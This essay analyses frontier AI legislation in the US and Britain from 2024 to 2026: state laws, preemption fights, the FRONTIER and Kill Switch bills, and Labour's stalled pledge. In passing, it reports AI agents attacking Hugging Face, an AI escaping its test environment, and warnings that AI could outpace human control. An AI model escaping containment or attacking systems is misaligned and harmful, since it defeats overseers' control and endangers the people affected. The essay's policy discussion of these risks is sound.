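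In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security". Term limits barred him from running for governor again, so California's voters could not punish him for the veto. He was a likely presidential candidate for 2028 and may have been thinking of technology donors. But any governor of California has reason to protect an industry that pays a large share of the state's taxes.

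Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations, Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law imposes no duty to prevent catastrophes and no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a provision for outside audits before the final vote.

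### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Its original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

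| Bill | Bars release of a dangerous model | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations |
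| RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The first attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote it so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced such laws. He then offered Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She accepted and then withdrew, saying the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

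The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once the deal collapsed, the freeze was going to lose, so its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn's withdrawal is more informative. She was about to run for governor of a state with many musicians, who feared AI copies of their voices. But 17 Republican governors had also objected to the freeze, and some of them did not want Washington to take away their powers.

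*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating a new version in November. Congress did not pass that one either. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. It also asked for a draft federal law to override state ones, except in areas such as child safety. Illinois passed its bill five months later, so the order did not deter every state.

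### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined new federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson called it a "generational mistake", ArcaMax reported. His advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had just begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's state against preemption.

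The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that copies congressional press releases. They introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
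| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Give a licensed outside assessor access to unredacted records at any time |

If an assessor finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to refer the model to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend its development or use. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the reporting rules could cost $1 million for each day the breach lasts, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

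In return, states could not impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people and businesses use AI. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

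Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats considered it unacceptable because of preemption, and that party leaders were angry that Trahan had proposed it without them.

### Kill switches and closed-door talks

Two days after the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

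The two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. If Congress passed both bills as written, the other would give the homeland security secretary a power that the FRONTIER Act withholds.

The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, negotiated with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that they were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state laws. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted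 on a role for government experts. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and in October Hashim and Irwin thought a deal was still far off.

Two other responses were public before the election. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could not pass a Republican Congress. Trump's Super Intelligence Force did not need a vote in Congress, but as a presidential task force it could not create new legal duties for companies.

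### Two proposals after the election

On November 18 Newsom released the report calling for emergency shutdown powers. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the report also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and state authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement. The next day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

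Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act the same week. It changed the federal rules from a maximum to a minimum that states could exceed, and added recursive self-improvement as a type of catastrophic risk. In June and July, when a bill needed Republican support to get out of committee, Trahan had proposed blocking state laws. After Democrats won both houses, she no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

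The election explains the new section on self-improvement less well. On November 5 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes panic among safety researchers at the finding. A lawmaker who read METR's report would have had reason to add the section even if the Democrats had lost.

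### Threats to spend money

The RAISE Act seems to be the clearest case of campaign money weakening a bill. Hochul obtained the weaker version the month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, and less than a year before her own election.

But California's frontier bills had already followed the same course. Wiener scaled back SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it a year before Leading the Future existed, and New York's amendments copied much of what California had settled on. Companies can already weaken a bill by hiring lobbyists, threatening to move jobs and offering expert objections. Hochul could also argue that matching California would spare companies two sets of rules. The threat of advertising may have helped the industry in Albany, but it probably wasn't needed to weaken the bill.

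Leading the Future was also a less consistent threat than lawmakers might have feared. It supported Moran despite his Kill Switch Act and largely stopped attacking candidates after the Bores race. The proposals of November 2026 were stricter than those of the summer.

Safety groups used the same tactic on Trahan. She narrowed her bill's preemption after ARI's advertisements, but she had also heard objections from colleagues and from groups that spent nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) quotes her in June saying "something needs to happen this year", and that urgency gave her a reason to compromise with anyone who could bring votes.

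### Children and electricity bills before catastrophes

Child safety repeatedly took priority over catastrophic risk in Washington. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a committee session on the Senate's AI bill before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on legislation for children. Trump's preemption order and the FRONTIER Act both exempted state child safety laws. Parents had testified in Congress about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. There was no similar testimony about an AI catastrophe because none had happened.

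Visible harm was not always enough to pass a law, though. Newsom signed SB 53, which dealt with less visible harms, two weeks before he signed a law on companion chatbots. On the same day as the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from minors, because he feared it would amount to a ban. Congress has also failed to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, although voters could see the problem on their monthly electricity bills.

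The cost to companies predicts these results better. A company with $500 million in revenue can publish a safety framework cheaply, and the leading developers already had such documents, but losing young users or paying for a power line is expensive. Visible harms do seem to affect which subjects a committee takes up first and which state laws Congress is willing to override.

### Incidents and the time to act

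Lawmakers often regulate an industry only after an accident, and then have little time before attention moves on. The summer of 2026 appears to fit this pattern. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, also cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week".

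This explanation only partly fits the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors had released most of its main ideas seven weeks earlier, so the incident gave them a better argument for a bill they had nearly finished. Trahan said Congress needed to act "before the next major incident". Lieu and Moran introduced their bill so soon after the attack that they had probably started work on it beforehand too.

The period for action did not prove short either. Interest in Congress was greater in November than in July, but companies had disclosed more intrusions in between and the METR report had appeared, so attention had no quiet period in which to fade. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned in Rep. Jay Obernolte's release that the window to "get AI policy right is closing". Four months later, Congress had still passed nothing, but the window remained open.

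The government acted faster after an incident when a regulator already had the necessary power, as the FCC did after the fake Biden call. Congress had to agree on a new regulator and on what would happen to state laws, and the Hugging Face attack did not resolve either question.

### Credit before the next vote

Politicians cannot easily claim credit for preventing a catastrophe. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew distinguished between claiming credit for a result and taking a position that voters like. A member of Congress who introduces a bill has taken a position, even if the bill never passes. Most federal activity on frontier AI in 2026 was position-taking.

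The RAISE Act let Hochul claim credit with voters before any company had to comply with it. She signed it 11 months before her election, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The delay also had practical reasons, since New York had to set up an office to enforce the law and companies needed time to prepare.

Transparency laws suit politicians for a similar reason. A governor can point to published safety frameworks within months, while the benefits of an audit or a duty of care may not be visible for years. But the academics who advised Newsom also recommended transparency, because they thought policymakers needed better evidence about the risks. He could have signed SB 53 on their advice, without considering political credit.

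Irwin expects the wish for quick results to grow. In her view, voters in 2028 will judge whether politicians did anything about AI, and laws passed before then must change how people feel in their daily lives. A law that lowered electricity bills or limited addictive chatbots could do that, unlike emergency powers that nobody had to use, even if those powers prevented a disaster.

### What the Democrats want

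Democrats had disagreed about AI well before they won. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described members choosing in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping rules of their own. The election brought in moderates from conservative states as well as progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed. Irwin describes several groups:

- Progressives close to Sanders want moratoriums on data centers and advanced AI, along with protection for workers, usually paid for by new taxes.
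- Business-friendly members prefer to slow AI development without banning it, and want agreements that share a data center's benefits with the surrounding community.
- Some members want to begin with what most people accept, such as extending California's and New York's disclosure rules to the whole country.
- Others have adopted the safety groups' demands for independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

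Many new members have no settled view. A party insider told Irwin, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that the party saw AI's rapid growth as a reason to act, a view most of these groups could agree with.

Committee chairs will decide much of what reaches a vote. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. Her plan did not mention preemption, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, replied that no compromise was possible without it. In November, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who disliked the preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, previewed the SAFE AI Act with Celeste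 Maloy, a Utah Republican.

### Sixty votes and a signature

The Democrats and their allies will have 56 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks four Republican votes will be easier to win after the party's losses, and that members of both parties will be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a stronger law than the July FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

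Republican senators dropped the freeze on state laws from a bill in 2025, which gives his prediction some support. But removing a provision is easier than agreeing on a new regulator, and some of the Republicans most worried about AI lost their seats or, like Mike Rogers in Michigan, failed to win one.

Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, with their 259 seats, 31 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and because AI companies will soften their opposition in case a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. Trump dismissed the danger in September, but his own task force was soon studying it, so his dismissal doesn't reliably predict whether he would sign.

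Federal preemption of state AI laws would be the most obvious thing to offer Trump, who has tried to override those laws since 2025. But it is also the issue that most divides Democrats, and it could block stricter rules that California is preparing. States may therefore act before the federal government. Hashim and colleagues call them the best hope for fast action, while acknowledging that some researchers expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027.

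### Does public pressure produce bad rules?

Critics argue that frightened voters push politicians toward rules that sound strong but work badly. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would stop working and when it would be justified. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, switching it off for an hour could endanger more people than the fault that prompted the order.

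Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Democrats are panicking when they could use existing laws. Wimbish and Dayen also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down because they are spending too much money, in which case new safety laws would address the wrong problem.

Existing laws mostly punish harm after it happens. That may be enough for fraud or a fake robocall, but it offers little protection against an accident that kills thousands of people or that a bankrupt company cannot pay for. Frazier's questions are harder to dismiss, though legislators can answer them in a bill. The July FRONTIER Act names the official who gives the order and requires written reasons. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the government made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing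 and go to court.

That bill also had flaws, even though it was drafted more slowly. One was a test that came from weeks of consultation with experts and companies rather than from a campaign promise. Assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. If the assessors multiplied the damage by its probability, the risk would come to $50 billion and the model would pass, although many of the people in danger might receive none of the benefits.

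## 2024 to 2026: Labour's pledge to regulate frontier AI in Britain

In June 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised voters binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In July it won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Unlike American supporters of frontier AI rules, Labour did not have to bargain over preemption, a filibuster or a possible veto, but by December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill.

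### From Bletchley to the manifesto

Labour made its promise in response to a summit that Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The companies' commitments were voluntary, and existing regulators oversaw other uses of AI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) explained.

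Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, said this left Britain behind the United States and the EU. In February 2024 he promised a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Companies would also have had to tell the government before training a model above a certain capability. Transformer reported that Kyle also wanted to put the institute on "a statutory footing".

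In its 2024 manifesto, *Change*, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge was part of a single sentence on page 35 that also included a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Earlier on the page, Labour promised to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to data centers. The manifesto did not say which promise would take priority if they conflicted.

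Party literature hardly mentioned AI at the 2019 election, according to Tucker's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* (2024). In 2024 most parties mentioned it. The Conservative wording in the table comes from Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy*, and the party's spending figure comes from BusinessCloud.

| Party | In its own words, 2024 | Other AI proposals |
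|---|---|---|
| Labour | "binding regulation" | Data centers, AI to detect cancer |
| Conservatives | AI will "accelerate human progress in the 21st century" | £1.5 billion for large-scale computing, more AI experts in the civil service |
| Liberal Democrats | A "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" | A say for citizens in how society uses AI |
| Greens | A "precautionary regulatory approach" | Rules aligned with Europe's, protection for workers |
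| Reform UK | No AI pledge | None |

Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens together won just over half of the vote, so most voters chose a party that had promised new AI rules, though few are likely to have done so for that reason. Labour's pledge was narrower than the other two parties' pledges because it covered only a few developers and not the many businesses that use AI.

### Two years of delay

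The government showed the first sign of hesitation within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out its planned laws, the King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. None of the roughly 40 bills announced in the speech was an AI bill, and the law firm Bird & Bird found no explanation of what the requirements would be.

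By January 2025 the government was presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. According to Crowther in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer was a "full-on AI believer" who saw the technology as an answer to problems in both the economy and public services. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) announced zones with faster planning for AI infrastructure, as well as £14 billion of investment and 13,250 jobs from technology firms. That is about £1 million per job, so most of the money was probably for buildings and machines. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that the government lacked a joined-up vision and had "latched on to the promise" of AI.

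Labour's change fits the pattern in parliamentary speeches, where governing parties are more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity. Sunak was an exception because he talked about the dangers while in office, and Labour ministers now criticized him for it. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, said Sunak's government had spent too much time on "doomsday scenarios", according to UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025).

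Relations with the United States gave ministers another reason to wait. In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Guardian reported later that month that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay close to the new administration.

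The bill then got caught up in a dispute over copyright. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians and writers, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, campaigned against the idea. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose the works they used. LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* (2025) warned that voters might see a choice between growing the economy and protecting artists, and that the Conservatives or Reform could exploit this.

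In June 2025 Kyle decided to prepare a larger bill covering both safety and copyright, which postponed any law by at least a year. The wider scope also made agreement harder, because the bill now had to satisfy the music and publishing industries as well as the few developers that a short bill on safety tests would have affected.

The larger bill did not appear either. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had made more progress on Labour's other AI promises.

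| Labour promise, 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding rules for frontier developers | No government bill |
| A statutory basis for the AI Safety Institute | New name, but no law |
| A ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | Parliament passed one in 2025 |
| Fewer planning barriers to data centers | AI Growth Zones with faster planning |

The two promises that moved forward, the deepfake ban and the planning changes, placed no new duty on frontier developers. Like the American state laws on election deepfakes, the ban applies to the people who make the images, and AI companies wanted the planning changes.

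### Andy Burnham and the superintelligence ban

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer in July 2026 after an unopposed contest for the Labour leadership. Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team wanted to use AI to improve public services and spread its economic benefits beyond London, but did not see AI as a priority in itself. Manthorpe asked whether this approach would survive "an AI shock".

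The first pressure came from a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, who introduced a bill on September 8 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would also create powers to monitor and control AI systems.

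Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. They were well connected but made up only about 5% of the two houses.

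The government refused to back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Without government support, the bill had little chance of passing. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but guarantees no further time to debate it. The second reading was set for Friday, November 13. On such Fridays, Ten Minute Rule bills come behind others in the queue, and a single MP's objection can stop a bill that the House has not had time to debate.

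Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* had described him as familiar with the safety arguments but not a "doomer" himself.

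At Labour's autumn conference, he argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. One that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but probably not a criminal charge. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over training, then dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training had happened there. Copyright law may therefore lead companies to train their models abroad,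 but it doesn't address whether those models are safe for people in Britain to use.

### Burnham's warning about control

In late November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. On November 30, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI. Organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the national cybersecurity center in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

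Burnham also read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. It also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

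Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four guardrails on which Burnham wanted international agreement:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

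The second and third resemble what Kyle had promised in 2024 to require by law. Burnham now asked companies to cooperate and hoped that the G20 would agree on a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defenses. The only bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers essential services, data centers and companies that manage other firms' IT, but does not regulate the development of frontier models.

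That morning Liz Kendall, who had been technology secretary under Starmer, wrote that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far". *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) proposed an AI minister in every department and much more money for British AI companies. Kendall supported human control and independent checks, but thought the effect on jobs was arguably more pressing than existential risk. She also warned that work on international standards could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027.

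### Where the parties stand

Britain has not held a general election since 2024, so that year's manifestos are the latest the parties have put to voters nationally. Labour has moved further from its manifesto than any other party. It now promises that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and it wants other countries to agree on how to ensure this before it legislates.

The Conservatives have not committed to a frontier AI law, and their 2024 program relied on voluntary testing. Some of their politicians want to go further. Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed the superintelligence letter. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced his own bill for an AI regulator, which the Lords debated in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief. The Liberal Democrats want a framework that covers all sectors, and their peers helped defeat the government over copyright.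 The Greens' precautionary approach would go further than Labour's pledge because it is not limited to a few developers.

Reform UK made no promise on AI in 2024. In 2025, after winning control of several English councils, it said it would use AI to look for wasteful spending in them. This was a plan to cut the cost of government, and it included little about how to regulate AI.

Support for a superintelligence ban crosses party lines, as the letter's signatories show. Any leader would therefore find it difficult to win votes by backing a ban, because voters would see politicians from other parties backing it too.

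### Strong opinions, low salience

In polls, Britons strongly support AI regulation. In a March 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% said they would support making developers prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favored a ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such laws, and the question about proving safety mentioned no drawbacks, so the 87% probably overstates support for any real bill. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is stronger evidence, because British participants preferred safety when they had to choose it over innovation.

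There is much less evidence that AI decides British votes. In 2025, YouGov's regular tracker of the most important issues facing the country did not include AI among the possible answers. Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a ‘sovereign and safe AI’ policy*, doubted that people in Burnham's constituency of Makerfield were "losing sleep" over access to an American model.

AI may matter to voters as part of other issues, as it did in the United States. *UK Compass*, an analysis of British public opinion, reports that 74% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and 57% worry about its effect on personal freedom. It argues that people encounter AI through prices, hiring and health appointments without calling it AI. It also finds that voters who leave Labour tend to go to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform if they do not. If so, a frontier AI law might appeal to those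 who go to the Greens, but those who go to Reform would have little reason to believe it would work.

### The government's case

Ministers have never said that frontier AI needs no rules. In February 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive. Until it did, existing regulators would enforce safety, transparency and accountability, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

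The best argument for waiting is that the most powerful models come from the United States and China. Kendall wrote that national legislation alone would not deal with the most serious risks, because if AI is going to kill people in Britain, "it can just as easily do it from abroad". This is a good objection to relying on a British ban on superintelligence, but a weaker one to Labour's original pledge, since a law can set conditions for selling a model in Britain wherever it was built. The EU's AI Act does this, and its duties for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company could more easily withhold a model from it.

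The government can also point to the access it has gained without a law. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Companies might become less open with an institute that could punish them, but they can also withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, pressed Burnham on this point in November, asking whether the companies would accept his principles when Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the AI labs were themselves worried and saw a need for intervention, a concern that makes a law easier to pass but does not replace one.

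### Why Labour did not keep the pledge

Few voters knew about the pledge, so few would punish Labour for postponing or dropping it. But low public attention does not fully explain the delay, because governments pass many laws that hardly anybody follows, including most of the bills in a typical King's Speech. It also explains the events of late 2026 less well. By then cyberattacks were in the news and the prime minister himself was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", yet he still proposed no frontier AI bill.

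Fear of losing investment and American goodwill better explains the timing of the delay, since the bill slipped just as Starmer launched his growth plan and Trump returned to office. It cannot explain the vague King's Speech six months earlier. The fear may also have been exaggerated. Cavanaugh and Singer note that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States and that some data centers face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection, both of which matter more to a builder than a duty to share test results. California passed its own frontier AI law in 2025 and kept its leading AI companies. Britain's caution also did not secure lasting American goodwill. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025, but the United States suspended it three months later over trade disputes.

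Britain had more to lose than California because it depends on AI models made abroad. Manthorpe reports that the Trump administration cut off foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, which alarmed experts outside the United States. Coleman argued that Britain needed leverage, such as its own computing power, before it could secure binding safeguards. MPs questioning Narayan that July cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was concerned about a "US-centric model" of AI, according to the House of Commons transcript. A government worried about losing access to American models has reason not to provoke the companies or the president, even if it would like to rely less on those models.

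The lobby for the pledge was weak. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and MPs debated AI safety that month, with one citing a large cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 a peer urged the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to seek a treaty against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The creative industries had more influence because they had famous supporters, jobs in many constituencies and a specific government proposal to defeat. By September 2026 the safety campaign was asking for a ban on superintelligence, which ministers could reject without discussing the smaller promise in their manifesto.

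Campaign money probably had little to do with Labour giving up its bill. British law limits outside groups to spending less than £1 million on a general election campaign, so no MP had to fear an attack like the one on Alex Bores in New York. Labour's retreat therefore supports the view that AI companies do not need super PACs to avoid regulation.

Labour is late in fulfilling its pledge but could still do so, because the next general election need not take place until August 2029. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that Burnham's timetable could also change quickly. If he waits for the Manchester summit in November 2027 before introducing a bill, Labour will have less than two years to pass it and bring it into force.
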